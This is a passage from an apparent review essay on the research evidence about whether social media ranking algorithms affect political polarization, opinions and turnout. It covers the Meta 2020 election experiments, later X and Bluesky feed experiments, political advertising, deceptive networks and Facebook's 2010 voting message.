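But averages can hide large effects on a small number of people. Suppose a feed pushed one person in 200 a standard deviation toward extremism and had no effect on anyone else. The average would move by 0.005 SD, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Yet one in 200 of the 231 million American adults on Facebook is more than a million people. Tests on subgroups help only if researchers know in advance which people are at risk. The project's researchers have called for studies of the users most susceptible to like-minded content.

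### Individuals and whole societies

The objections so far would apply even if we cared only about individuals. A deeper one is that polarization is a property of a society, and an experiment on scattered individuals may miss how a society changes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument with an analogy to a power grid. Suppose engineers test whether surges in demand cause blackouts by creating surges at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, nothing fails, and they wrongly conclude that surges are harmless. If they instead overload many substations, the whole grid goes down, including the substations in the control group. The two groups again look alike, so the engineers reach the same wrong conclusion.

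Ordinary randomized experiments assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's result, which is false on social media. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranker and shared, and a control user may see fewer angry posts because a friend in the treatment group stopped sharing them. Publishers and politicians also write for the feed most people have, so they had no reason to change their posts when a few thousand people got a different feed in 2020.

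Suppose that changing your feed lowers your hostility toward the other party by 0.03 SD, and that you also take on some fraction of any change in the average hostility of the people you know. An experiment that changes your feed but not your friends' feeds would measure 0.03. Nobody knows the real fraction, but if it were half and everyone's feed changed, your friends' fall of 0.03 would lower your hostility by another 0.015, which would lower theirs in turn, and the total would approach 0.06. If the fraction were nine tenths, the total would approach 0.3, ten times what the experiment measured.

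Bak-Coleman and colleagues' second argument is that all of the 2020 experiments took something away, and removing a cause need not undo its effect. If researchers asked long-time users of Duolingo, the language-learning app, to stop for a week, the users would be as fluent as before, but this would not show that the app teaches nothing. Someone who became a committed partisan during ten years on Facebook may likewise remain one after six weeks away. Short tests can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, and the health benefits come much later.

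Researchers have tried to get around these problems with natural experiments, which use differences in when or where people got internet access or social media for reasons unrelated to politics. Because whole towns or regions gain access together, the results include the influence of friends and local media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find a "relatively consistent and concerning" pattern in this work, in which social media increased hate crimes, polarization and support for populists, and reduced trust. Unlike randomized experiments, these studies depend on the assumption that whatever brought social media to a place affected its politics in no other way. They also measure the effect of social media as a whole, so they provide little evidence about the ranker.

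Randomized experiments have also produced conflicting results. The 2018 deactivation experiment in the United States found less polarization among people who left Facebook, while one in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that those who left had more animosity toward other groups. Two experiments in which people followed political accounts or subscribed to political outlets had opposite effects on polarization.

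The argument from complexity explains how a large effect could produce a null result, but it gives no reason to think that the large effect exists. The same argument could be made about any null experiment on a social question. Interactions between people can also shrink an effect. If calmer feeds for everyone led the angriest politicians to spend more on television, changing the whole country's feeds might have a smaller effect than experiments on individual feeds suggest. So the 2020 results leave the society-wide effect uncertain in both directions, and they rule out a large effect less firmly than a quick reading would suggest.

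Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the uncertainty. Researchers could change the feeds of whole clusters of connected people, run experiments for longer, test new features instead of only removing old ones, and simulate how individual changes add up. They also think researchers should study particular design choices rather than the overall effect of social media, since no government is going to abolish it.

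### Cunningham's estimate

Tom Cunningham, an economist and data scientist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, has tried to quantify the gap between the effects measured in the experiments and the effect on society as a whole. In an evaluation for the Integrity Institute, he concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to American polarization.

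| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a changed feed on affective polarization | Under 0.03 SD | Measured in three Facebook experiments |
| Rise in US affective polarization over 40 years | About 1.1 SD | Measured in national surveys |
| Multiplier from the experiments to society | 10 to 20 | Cunningham's rough judgement |
| Largest society-wide effect that fits | 0.3 to 0.6 SD | 0.03 × the multiplier |
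| Share of the 40-year rise | About 27% to 55% | The previous row divided by 1.1 |

The national trend, a rise of 1.1 SD over 40 years, averages about 0.028 SD a year. The experiments could not rule out an effect just under 0.03 SD, which would equal about a year of that trend. Commentators described the results as no effect, and Cunningham complains that hardly anyone discussed how large an effect the experiments could have missed.

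The multiplier rests on assumptions about six differences between the experiments and the growth of social media: depth, breadth, duration, timing, category and population. Cunningham estimates that the experiments cut one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15%, did not change the feeds of that person's friends and family, and lasted a month and a half. They also came after Facebook had sharply reduced the partisan content in circulation. Most of this is fair, but the 15% is a crude summary of quite different treatments, since the chronological feed raised the political share of what people saw. The feeds also stayed altered for about three months, and six weeks is roughly the time between the start of the treatment and the first survey after the election.

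Two assumptions are enough to reach a multiplier in this range. If removing all political content had about seven times the effect of removing 15% of it, and people's friends doubled the effect as in the example above, the multiplier would be about 13 before counting any extra time. The deactivation experiment, published the year after Cunningham wrote, provides a check on the first assumption. Leaving Facebook removed all of its political content, and the data rule out a fall in affective polarization larger than 0.062 SD, which is about twice the 0.03 SD limit from the feed experiments, not seven times.

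The effect of years of exposure is the hardest part to estimate. If an effect of 0.03 SD built up every six weeks and never faded, it would reach 2.6 SD in ten years, more than double the rise in polarization since the 1980s. So the true six-week effect must be well below 0.03 SD, or most of it must fade, or both. How fast it fades matters more than any other number here, and the 2020 experiments didn't measure it.

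Cunningham goes further and says the results are consistent with social media being entirely responsible for the rise. His own figures fall short of this, because 20 times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD, and the rise was 1.1 SD. The claim is more plausible for the period since social media appeared. If polarization rose at a steady pace, about half of the rise, or 0.55 SD, came in the second 20 years, and a multiplier of about 18 would be enough. These figures are also upper limits. If the true effect in the experiments was zero, multiplying it still gives zero, and if it was 0.005 SD, a multiplier of 20 gives 0.1 SD.

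Cunningham doesn't believe that social media caused most of the rise in affective polarization, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread plenty of partisan argument. People in other countries use social media too, but affective polarization has not increased similarly there.

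These facts are better evidence on the national trend than the experiments are, but they leave some room for an indirect effect. People without internet access still watch politicians who may have become less civil to get attention online, and talk to relatives who use Facebook. Malhotra similarly suggests that social media could be accelerating partisanship among candidates, campaign staff and interest groups, who have an outsized role in public debate. An experiment on ordinary users would miss such an effect. The international comparison is harder to dismiss, though a feed might do more damage in a country with two parties and partisan television.

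### Wagner's verdict and Meta's reading

Who ran the experiments also affects what their results can show. Wagner watched 350 online meetings of the research team and interviewed 41 people, spending more than 500 hours in all. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he explains how studies he considered rigorous and trustworthy could still amount to "independence by permission".

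The academics controlled the design and the interpretation, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Early on, some academics wanted to invent changes to Facebook that might reduce polarization or help people recognize true claims. Meta would not build new kinds of intervention, so every experiment removed or turned down something Facebook already had. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a feed designed to reduce hostility would work. Stray and colleagues took up that question four years later with a browser extension.

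Meta also controlled access to data. The academics could check the analysis code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they never had individual users' data on their own computers. The lead researchers on one paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, which researchers would need to study how a changed feed affects people's friends, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the company could have provided network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether the refusal was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything.

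Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected those papers to be the least likely to show large effects. One innocent reason for this order was that the experiments were the quickest to analyse. But Wagner warned that the first papers would get the most attention even if later ones found more, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, published by CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. So far, the later experiments have not overturned the early results on polarization.

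Team members González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agree that companies have too much power over data but reject the charge that the project gave Meta control over how to code its variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* counters that research relying on a platform's own classifiers is hard for anyone else to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. The disclosure criticism seems to me the stronger of the two, because readers can't interpret any of the comparisons without knowing what the control group saw. Malhotra's practical defence is that researchers who want a company's internal data can either work with the company or wait for the law to change.

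Meta's interpretation went well beyond the papers. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to a growing body of research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization or meaningfully affect political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. He conceded that the studies would not settle every debate.

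The word "alone" makes the first half of that statement easy to defend, since almost nobody had argued that Facebook was the only cause. Wagner made the same point, noting that American polarization is centuries older than social media. The second half is too strong because it turns a lack of detectable effects over three months into a general claim about the platforms and ignores the natural experiments that suggest otherwise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite a review of almost 500 papers, many of which linked social media use to polarization and the success of populist parties. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner said the journal was right. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker, the lead academics, protested. Clegg also wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout",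 which is hard to reconcile with what Wagner saw.

### Which hypotheses survive

For American adults in the autumn of 2020, the experiments are strong evidence against these claims:

- Giving people a chronological feed, hiding reshares or showing a third fewer posts from their own side would noticeably reduce partisan hostility within three months.
- People's opinions on issues such as immigration depend on a steady supply of Facebook posts, and would shift after a few weeks without them.
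- Posts from sources that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught are what keep the average user hostile or misinformed.

The experiments leave these possibilities open:

- Years of social media use made people more hostile, and the hostility remains when they stop.
- Rankers influence a whole country by changing how politicians, publishers and friends behave, including toward people who never open the app.
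- Feeds have large effects on a small minority, or on people who are still forming their opinions.
- Adding partisan content to a feed polarizes people even though removing it doesn't calm them.
- A different ranker, or Facebook's own ranker before 2020, moves opinions more than the one the researchers tested.

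## Experiments on X that did move opinions

The 2020 experiments left open whether adding a ranked feed changes people's opinions even if removing it doesn't, and whether feeds on other platforms have more influence than Facebook's. Researchers have since studied both questions on X without the company's help. Some of their experiments changed political opinions, but the effects were small and limited to certain opinions and certain changes to the feed.

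### Switching the ranker on and off

In the summer of 2023, all X users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment that did not require X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they normally used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks. Participants could earn up to $10. Of the 6,043 who finished the first survey, 4,965 also finished the last one, and dropout rates were similar for both feeds.

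Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had switched to the chronological one. Random assignment moved about half of each group to the other feed. The study therefore tested both switching the ranker off for people who were used to it, as the Meta team had done on Facebook and Instagram, and switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed, which none of the Meta experiments did. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

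Switching the ranker on moved people to the right. An index combining all the questions about policy and current news rose by 0.12 SD (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would move someone in the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile of conservatism. Switching the ranker off had no detectable effect. The table gives the raw averages, in percent, for three of the questions.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
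|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans (such as inflation, immigration and crime) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative about Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

When the ranker was switched off, the index rose by 0.017 SD. It should have fallen by about 0.12 SD if switching the ranker off undid the effect of switching it on. The p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which rules out anything close to a full reversal.

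Turning the ranker on led people to care more about crime and think less of Zelensky, but turning it on or off did not change their partisanship or affective polarization. When it was turned on, the combined measure of the two moved by −0.004 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD, calculated from the p-value.

Gauthier and colleagues tested seven composite outcomes. The index's p-value of 0.004 stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by seven, a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. The separate results for policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine have p-values between 0.007 and 0.026 and would be less convincing alone.

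The shift came almost entirely from Republicans and Independents. Democrats barely moved, but the sample is too small to be sure that the groups differed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, interprets the results as people moving within their existing political outlook rather than converting to a new one.

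### How follows could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. They looked for evidence of each step in this process.

In the first survey, 784 participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in the chronological feed and in the ranked feed, and a language model labelled the posts. News organizations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%. The share of conservative posts was 14.6% in the chronological feed and 17.1% in the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts was 32.0% and 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed, partly because the sample contained more than twice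 as many Democrats as Republicans. Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, as expected from a ranker that optimizes for engagement.

People follow some of the accounts they discover in their feeds. Among the 2,387 participants who agreed to share their account names, those who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one, by 0.18 SD. Switching didn't increase the number of liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. The ranker had promoted liberal and conservative activists by about the same number of percentage points, so this promotion doesn't fully explain why only conservative activists gained followers.

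Those follows also change the chronological feed, so switching back to it would not have restored participants' old feeds. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the Following tab was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

This would explain why switching the ranker off did not change opinions. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably already followed the activists it recommended. When they moved to the chronological feed, they saw more posts from news outlets but kept following the same kinds of accounts. The table of raw averages fits this explanation, since after seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave nearly the same answers as people who had been on it all along.

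Each step has some support, but the samples are small. The researchers could check the follows of only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, and only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. The follows may not have caused the change in opinion, since people on the ranked feed were seeing more conservative posts anyway. The researchers also inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two different groups of people, not by switching the same people onto the ranked feed and then off again.

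### People who had chosen the chronological feed

That comparison is the study's main weakness. The quarter of participants who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the rest, more likely to have a college degree (63% compared with 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%).

The researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on the characteristics they had measured, and the results held. They also used those characteristics to predict how likely each person was to have chosen the chronological feed, and found that people's responses didn't vary with that likelihood. But they couldn't measure every difference, and they give the example of a desire for control, which might lead someone to choose the chronological feed and also to react differently to the ranked one.

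This problem undermines the claim that the effect is permanent. Perhaps the ranker had moved the other 76% years earlier and they never moved back, or perhaps it never moved them, because they were a different sort of person. It doesn't undermine the finding that the ranker moved opinions, because that finding compares people who all started on the chronological feed and whom YouGov assigned at random. An experiment that randomly assigned new users to one feed or the other would avoid the problem, as would one that switched the ranker on for some weeks and then off.

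The results also come from one platform at one time. X has since rebuilt its system and repeatedly changed the weights, so the ranker that Gauthier and colleagues tested no longer exists. An earlier study, which they cite, found that Twitter's ranker already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so the tilt isn't by itself evidence of what any owner wanted. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift could be a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the same design could push opinion the other way in another country.

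### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching from one feed to another changes thousands of posts at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, November 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiment changed the position of only one kind of post.

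Participants installed a browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues later used. Whenever they opened their For You feed, a large language model looked for posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or animosity toward the other party. The University of Washington's *study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) gives examples such as posts that advocate violence or reject cooperation between the parties. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

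The earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure. The model checked each political post for eight signs, including support for undemocratic practices and biased evaluation of facts, and flagged posts with at least four as hostile. Flagged posts made up about 11% of the average participant's feed. The researchers left all feeds unchanged for the first three days to set a baseline. Then 727 people took part in an experiment on reducing hostile posts and 529 in one on increasing them, each with its own control group. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and the second raised it by 23% by adding posts from other participants' feeds that matched the reader's politics.

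In the published version, showing people fewer hostile posts warmed their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point feeling thermometer, and showing them more cooled their feelings by about the same amount. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either is alone. The 2024 version reported warming of 2.11 points (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and cooling of 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments had separate control groups and both found effects in the predicted direction, which would rarely happen by chance. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

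How long the change lasts is unknown, because participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. Some of it may fade quickly. Surveys inside the feed found a slightly larger warming of 3.24 points while people were still scrolling. They also found that people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, but these differences were no longer significant in the final survey.

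Commentators have made the two-point shift sound larger by expressing it as years of change. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes shifts that would previously have taken at least three years. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares a lasting change in a whole country with volunteers' answers one day after their feeds went back to normal. The volunteers also read more politics than most people. The researchers accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social posts, and asked them to use X every day through a web browser, where the extension worked.

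### Longer tests and other platforms

Stray and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a replication, and it ran much longer. By the final survey, participants had used an altered feed for three to four months, and the small average fall in affective polarization was still detectable across the study. People therefore don't seem to return to their old hostility while they are still using a calmer feed. The researchers didn't report what happened after the feeds returned to normal.

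Of the five alternative rankers, the one that raised constructive posts and lowered hostile ones reduced affective polarization by 0.042 SD, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044 SD. A ranker that raised constructive posts without lowering hostile ones had no significant effect by itself. Stray and colleagues suggest that lowering hostile posts may be an important part of what works. However, the difference between the two rankers that raised constructive posts was not statistically significant, and the best results out of five tend to be overestimates.

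They too placed weekly survey questions in people's feeds, including one about warmth toward the other party and one about feeling angry, sad or disgusted. Unlike Piccardi, they found no significant effects on any of the answers, possibly because few people responded. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which makes bias less likely, but the late results come from far fewer people than the full sample of 9,386.

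Bluesky, a smaller platform that works much like X, lets outside developers build feeds and offer them to users, so researchers need neither an extension nor the company's permission. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues assigned participants to different Bluesky feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election and asked them to log in twice a day (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). According to Northwestern University (2026), an engagement-based feed amplified toxic and moralized political posts, and a fairly simple redesign reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable overall.

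Brady's main questions measured how hostile people thought others were, including what share of Bluesky posts they thought was toxic and how much they thought each party disliked the other. Warmth toward the other party, positions on issues and voting intentions were exploratory outcomes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what rankers amplify, and how a different design could change it, than about whether feeds change people's own politics. In an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, simple changes to how software selects content also altered the beliefs people formed, although the experiment did not use a commercial platform's own ranker.

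### What calmer feeds cost a platform

A company deciding whether to adopt one of these feeds would want to know whether people would use it less. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's ranker raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi's team found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reshares, but their sample was too small to rule out a change that a company would care about. For instance, the reshare rate was 1.07% in the group that saw more hostile posts and 0.52% in the control group, and even that difference was not significant.

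Stray and colleagues had more data, and four of their five rankers appeared to increase time spent on X. The fifth, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, significantly reduced it. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of the ranker that added news and the one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts users didn't follow, which may have pushed out posts they cared about.

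The ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered hostile ones avoided most of these drawbacks. It reduced polarization, increased trust in other people, and had no significant effect on the experience index. A platform that wanted a less hostile feed would probably start with this ranker, although the test did not show how creators would respond.

### How the effects compare

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Political outcome | Estimate or limit |
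|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranker switched on, seven weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.12 SD to the right (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Same | Same | Partisanship and affective polarization | No change, margin about 0.04 SD |
| Same | Ranker switched off, seven weeks | Policy and news attitudes | No change, about −0.03 to 0.06 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or up, one week | Warmth toward the other party | About 2 points warmer or colder |
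| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Five alternative rankers, months | Affective polarization | Down 0.027 SD, or 1.5 points on the thermometer gap |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook | Ranker switched off, three months | Affective polarization | Under 0.03 SD |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | Fewer like-minded sources, three months | Eight attitudes | Within 0.12 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Account deactivated, five extra weeks | Issue polarization | Within 0.04 SD |

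Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. The fall of 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found is within the 0.03 SD limit from the Meta feed experiments, so those experiments could easily have missed an effect of this size. Gauthier's null result on partisanship and affective polarization is also consistent with the Meta experiments.

Piccardi's two-point shift is harder to reconcile with the Meta experiments. Assuming warmth toward the other party has an SD of 20 to 30 points, the shift equals 0.07 to 0.10 SD, two or three times the Meta experiments' upper limit for affective polarization. Gauthier's shift of 0.12 SD matches the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out and is three times the upper limit in the deactivation experiment. Those experiments measured different outcomes, however, so the size of the gap depends on how much that difference matters.

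### Why results on X differed from Meta's

X carries far more politics than Facebook. Political posts made up about 47% of the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded and 32% of the feeds in Piccardi's experiment, compared with 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020. The X users in both studies probably see more politics than typical X users, but the gap is large enough that the same change to a feed would affect several times as many political posts on X. This only partly explains the larger effects on X, because switching off X's ranker changed opinions as little as switching off Facebook's did.

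That null result on X suggests that the direction of the switch matters. Direction would also explain why Meta's chronological-feed experiment found no change in opinions, since its participants had all been using the ranked feed. But the evidence comes from comparing people who had chosen different feeds, so the difference may reflect who those people were. Removing content can also have an effect, since Piccardi's participants were already using the For You feed and became warmer toward the other party when hostile posts moved down. To test the direction of the switch on Facebook, researchers would have to turn the ranker on for people who had not been using it.

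The choice of outcome is a better-supported explanation, because Gauthier and colleagues measured both opinions on specific topics and party loyalty in the same people at the same time. Opinions about the Trump investigations, which were in the news that summer, and about a foreign president changed, while party loyalty did not. In the Meta experiments too, knowledge of recent events changed more than political attitudes did.

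The Meta team also concentrated on polarization, and measures of polarization can miss a shift in one direction. If everyone in a country moved to the right by the same amount, the distance between the parties would not change, so a polarization index would not change either. The Meta outcome closest to a measure of direction was the presidential vote in the deactivation experiment. People who deactivated Facebook voted slightly less for Trump, which is consistent with the feed having pushed opinion to the right, but the result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

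Piccardi's experiment and the Meta team's both measured partisan warmth, so the choice of outcome can't explain why their results differed. A better explanation is that Piccardi's intervention was more precisely targeted. On Facebook, replacing the ranker with a chronological feed cut uncivil posts by almost half, but such posts were only about 3% of what people saw, so the change removed one or two posts in every hundred. Piccardi's extension moved about ten posts in every hundred out of reach and left the rest of the feed alone. The teams defined hostile posts differently, so the comparison is rough, but the treatment on X was probably several times stronger.

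Stray and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports this explanation. Their most comparable ranker also targeted hostile posts but had a smaller effect than Piccardi's. Stray's participants still saw unaltered feeds on their phones, whereas Piccardi had asked participants to use X only on the web.

Selecting specific posts seems to work for raising hostility as well as lowering it. Piccardi's team added an average of only 11 hostile posts a day to people's feeds, with a median of about five. This cooled people's feelings toward the other party by roughly as much as moving down an average of 85 posts a day warmed them. Real users of X wrote the posts, and the only new component was a language model that could recognize them.

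## Deliberate use of feeds by advertisers, deceptive networks and owners

An engagement ranker has no political aim, but people with political aims use the feeds it produces. Advertisers buy space in them. Deceptive networks post from fake accounts and rely on real users to share the posts. Owners can change the ranking or put their own message at the top of everyone's feed. Researchers know most about the effects of advertising and least about the effects of owners' interventions, even though owners have the most control.

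### Political ads before the 2020 election

Digital ads grew from 2–3% of American political ad spending in 2016 to 18% in 2020, or $1.6 billion. Many people feared that campaigns would use personal data to find voters they could sway. The project that ran the 2020 feed experiments also tested the effects of political ads. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced political ads in people's feeds with other ads for the last six weeks of the campaign, from September 24 to November 3.

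The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including control groups that kept their usual ads. It removed all political ads for one Facebook group. For another, it removed only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or records of visitors to a campaign's website, or had aimed at people whom Facebook's software rated as similar to those on a list. Participants knew that their feeds might change but not that the study was about ads.

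The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, and the most exposed 1% saw 175 or more. The average American saw about eight a week on television before the elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012.

Campaigns mostly did not use these ads to win over undecided voters. Democratic presidential ads went mainly to Democrats and Republican ones mainly to Republicans. The strongest partisans saw the most ads, and independents saw the fewest. Advertisers had used their own data to target 62% of the political ads that Facebook users saw, so campaigns probably reached their own side on purpose. About 46% of presidential ads asked for donations and 17% collected information about users, while only 26% tried to persuade.

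Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes. The table gives the largest effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Effects larger than this ruled out |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, affective polarization, issue polarization, belief that the election was legitimate, political participation | 0.043 SD |
| Favourability toward Trump | 0.024 SD |
| Turnout, as people reported it | 0.69 percentage points |
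| Vote (Trump 1, Biden −1, anything else 0), with all political ads removed | 0.027 |

The paper prints the turnout limit as 0.0069 percentage points, which appears to be an error. Voters are coded as 1 and non-voters as 0, so 0.0069 is 0.69 percentage points. Even a sample this large could not detect a change of less than a hundredth of a point. For the Facebook users, official voting records give a wider range for the ads' effect on turnout, from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.3.

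Given these results, losing the Trump campaign's ads is unlikely to explain the possible fall in Trump votes in the deactivation experiment. Two thirds of the partisan presidential ads that participants saw were Democratic, and the estimates, though not significant, suggest that ads helped Biden among Democrats more than they helped Trump among Republicans. Removing both parties' ads would, if anything, have raised Trump's vote. If the fall was real, ordinary posts are a more likely cause.

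Political ads may give a campaign a good return even if an experiment detects no effect nationwide. Ads cost about $25 per thousand views, so the extra ads a party showed each of its own supporters cost about $1.39 over the six weeks. Allcott and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000, but an earlier estimate for television was only six net votes per $1,000. Facebook ads could therefore have been several times as cost-effective as television without the experiment detecting it.

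The experiment is strong evidence that the ads that campaigns ran had little effect on attitudes in the final weeks of a very well-covered race. It is much weaker evidence about ads aimed at undecided voters, because campaigns bought few such ads. Ads might also have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or in a local election where voters know little about the candidates.

### Deceptive networks

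Operators of deceptive networks coordinate several accounts and hide who is behind them. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 networks that Meta caught targeting Americans between June 2020 and February 2021. Meta classified 13 as efforts to manipulate public debate, from countries including Russia, Iran and the United States. The other 36 were moneymaking operations, many from the Balkans and South Asia, that posted about American politics, usually to draw clicks to their own websites.

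Together the networks reached at least 37 million adults on Facebook, or 15% of its active adult users in the United States, and 3 million on Instagram. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. The largest, run by Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, used fake profiles of Americans from many backgrounds. Another was a group in Kosovo that used a hijacked comedy Page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to sites that copied Fox News. Both the Kosovo group and the third network seem to have used politics to make money.

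Ordinary users did most of the distribution. Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million people on Facebook, while 13 million saw its posts through reshares by people outside the network. Yet fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw any network's posts reshared one. A network can reach a large audience by persuading a small share of real users to pass its posts on, and their friends have little reason to suspect a post from someone they know.

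A ranker that rewards expected reshares should help such posts, but the evidence is thin. Appel and colleagues found that participants in the 2020 experiments whose feeds were chronological or had no reshares saw fewer posts from the networks, but these participants also used Facebook less. Too few participants had seen any network posts for the researchers to tell whether exposure fell by more than the drop in use would explain.

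The networks' reach doesn't show how much they influenced people. Facebook counts a view when a post is on the screen for more than a quarter of a second, so the 37 million include people who scrolled past a single post. People reached on Facebook saw an average of fewer than five of the networks' posts in almost eight months, and most saw fewer than the average, since 1% of active users accounted for 55% of all views. In the 41 days before the election, the networks' posts made up 0.3% of the political posts seen by survey participants who saw any posts from the networks.

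The researchers also used surveys to look for signs that two of the moneymaking networks, the one from Kosovo and one from North Macedonia, had affected people's beliefs. People who had seen the networks' posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones and clicked on more partisan news. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what these people were like beforehand. For example, older Republicans who distrusted the media were more likely both to click on the North Macedonian network's posts and to doubt the election. Appel and colleagues warn against treating these results as proof of an effect or of its absence.

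Other evidence makes a large average effect unlikely. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' experiment removed far more posts from people's feeds than these networks supplied, and beliefs did not measurably change. This may not hold for the few people who saw network posts constantly.

Meta decided which accounts belonged to a network, and the academics could not verify those decisions. The figure of 37 million is probably too low, because Meta may have missed some networks, did not keep all the data on others, and supplied counts that left out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily.

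### Facebook's 2010 turnout message

The best-documented case of a platform changing political behaviour on purpose took place on the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010. Facebook put a message at the top of the feeds of about 60 million American adults. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and offered an "I Voted" button next to pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 other users got the message without the pictures, and another 600,000 got no message.

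Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues, some of them Facebook employees, matched millions of these users to official voting records. In a 2012 paper in *Nature*, they reported that people who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without pictures made no difference. They estimated that the campaign produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them cast by friends of people who had seen it. The estimate of the direct effect has a wide margin of error, but a repeat of the experiment in the 2012 presidential election also raised turnout.

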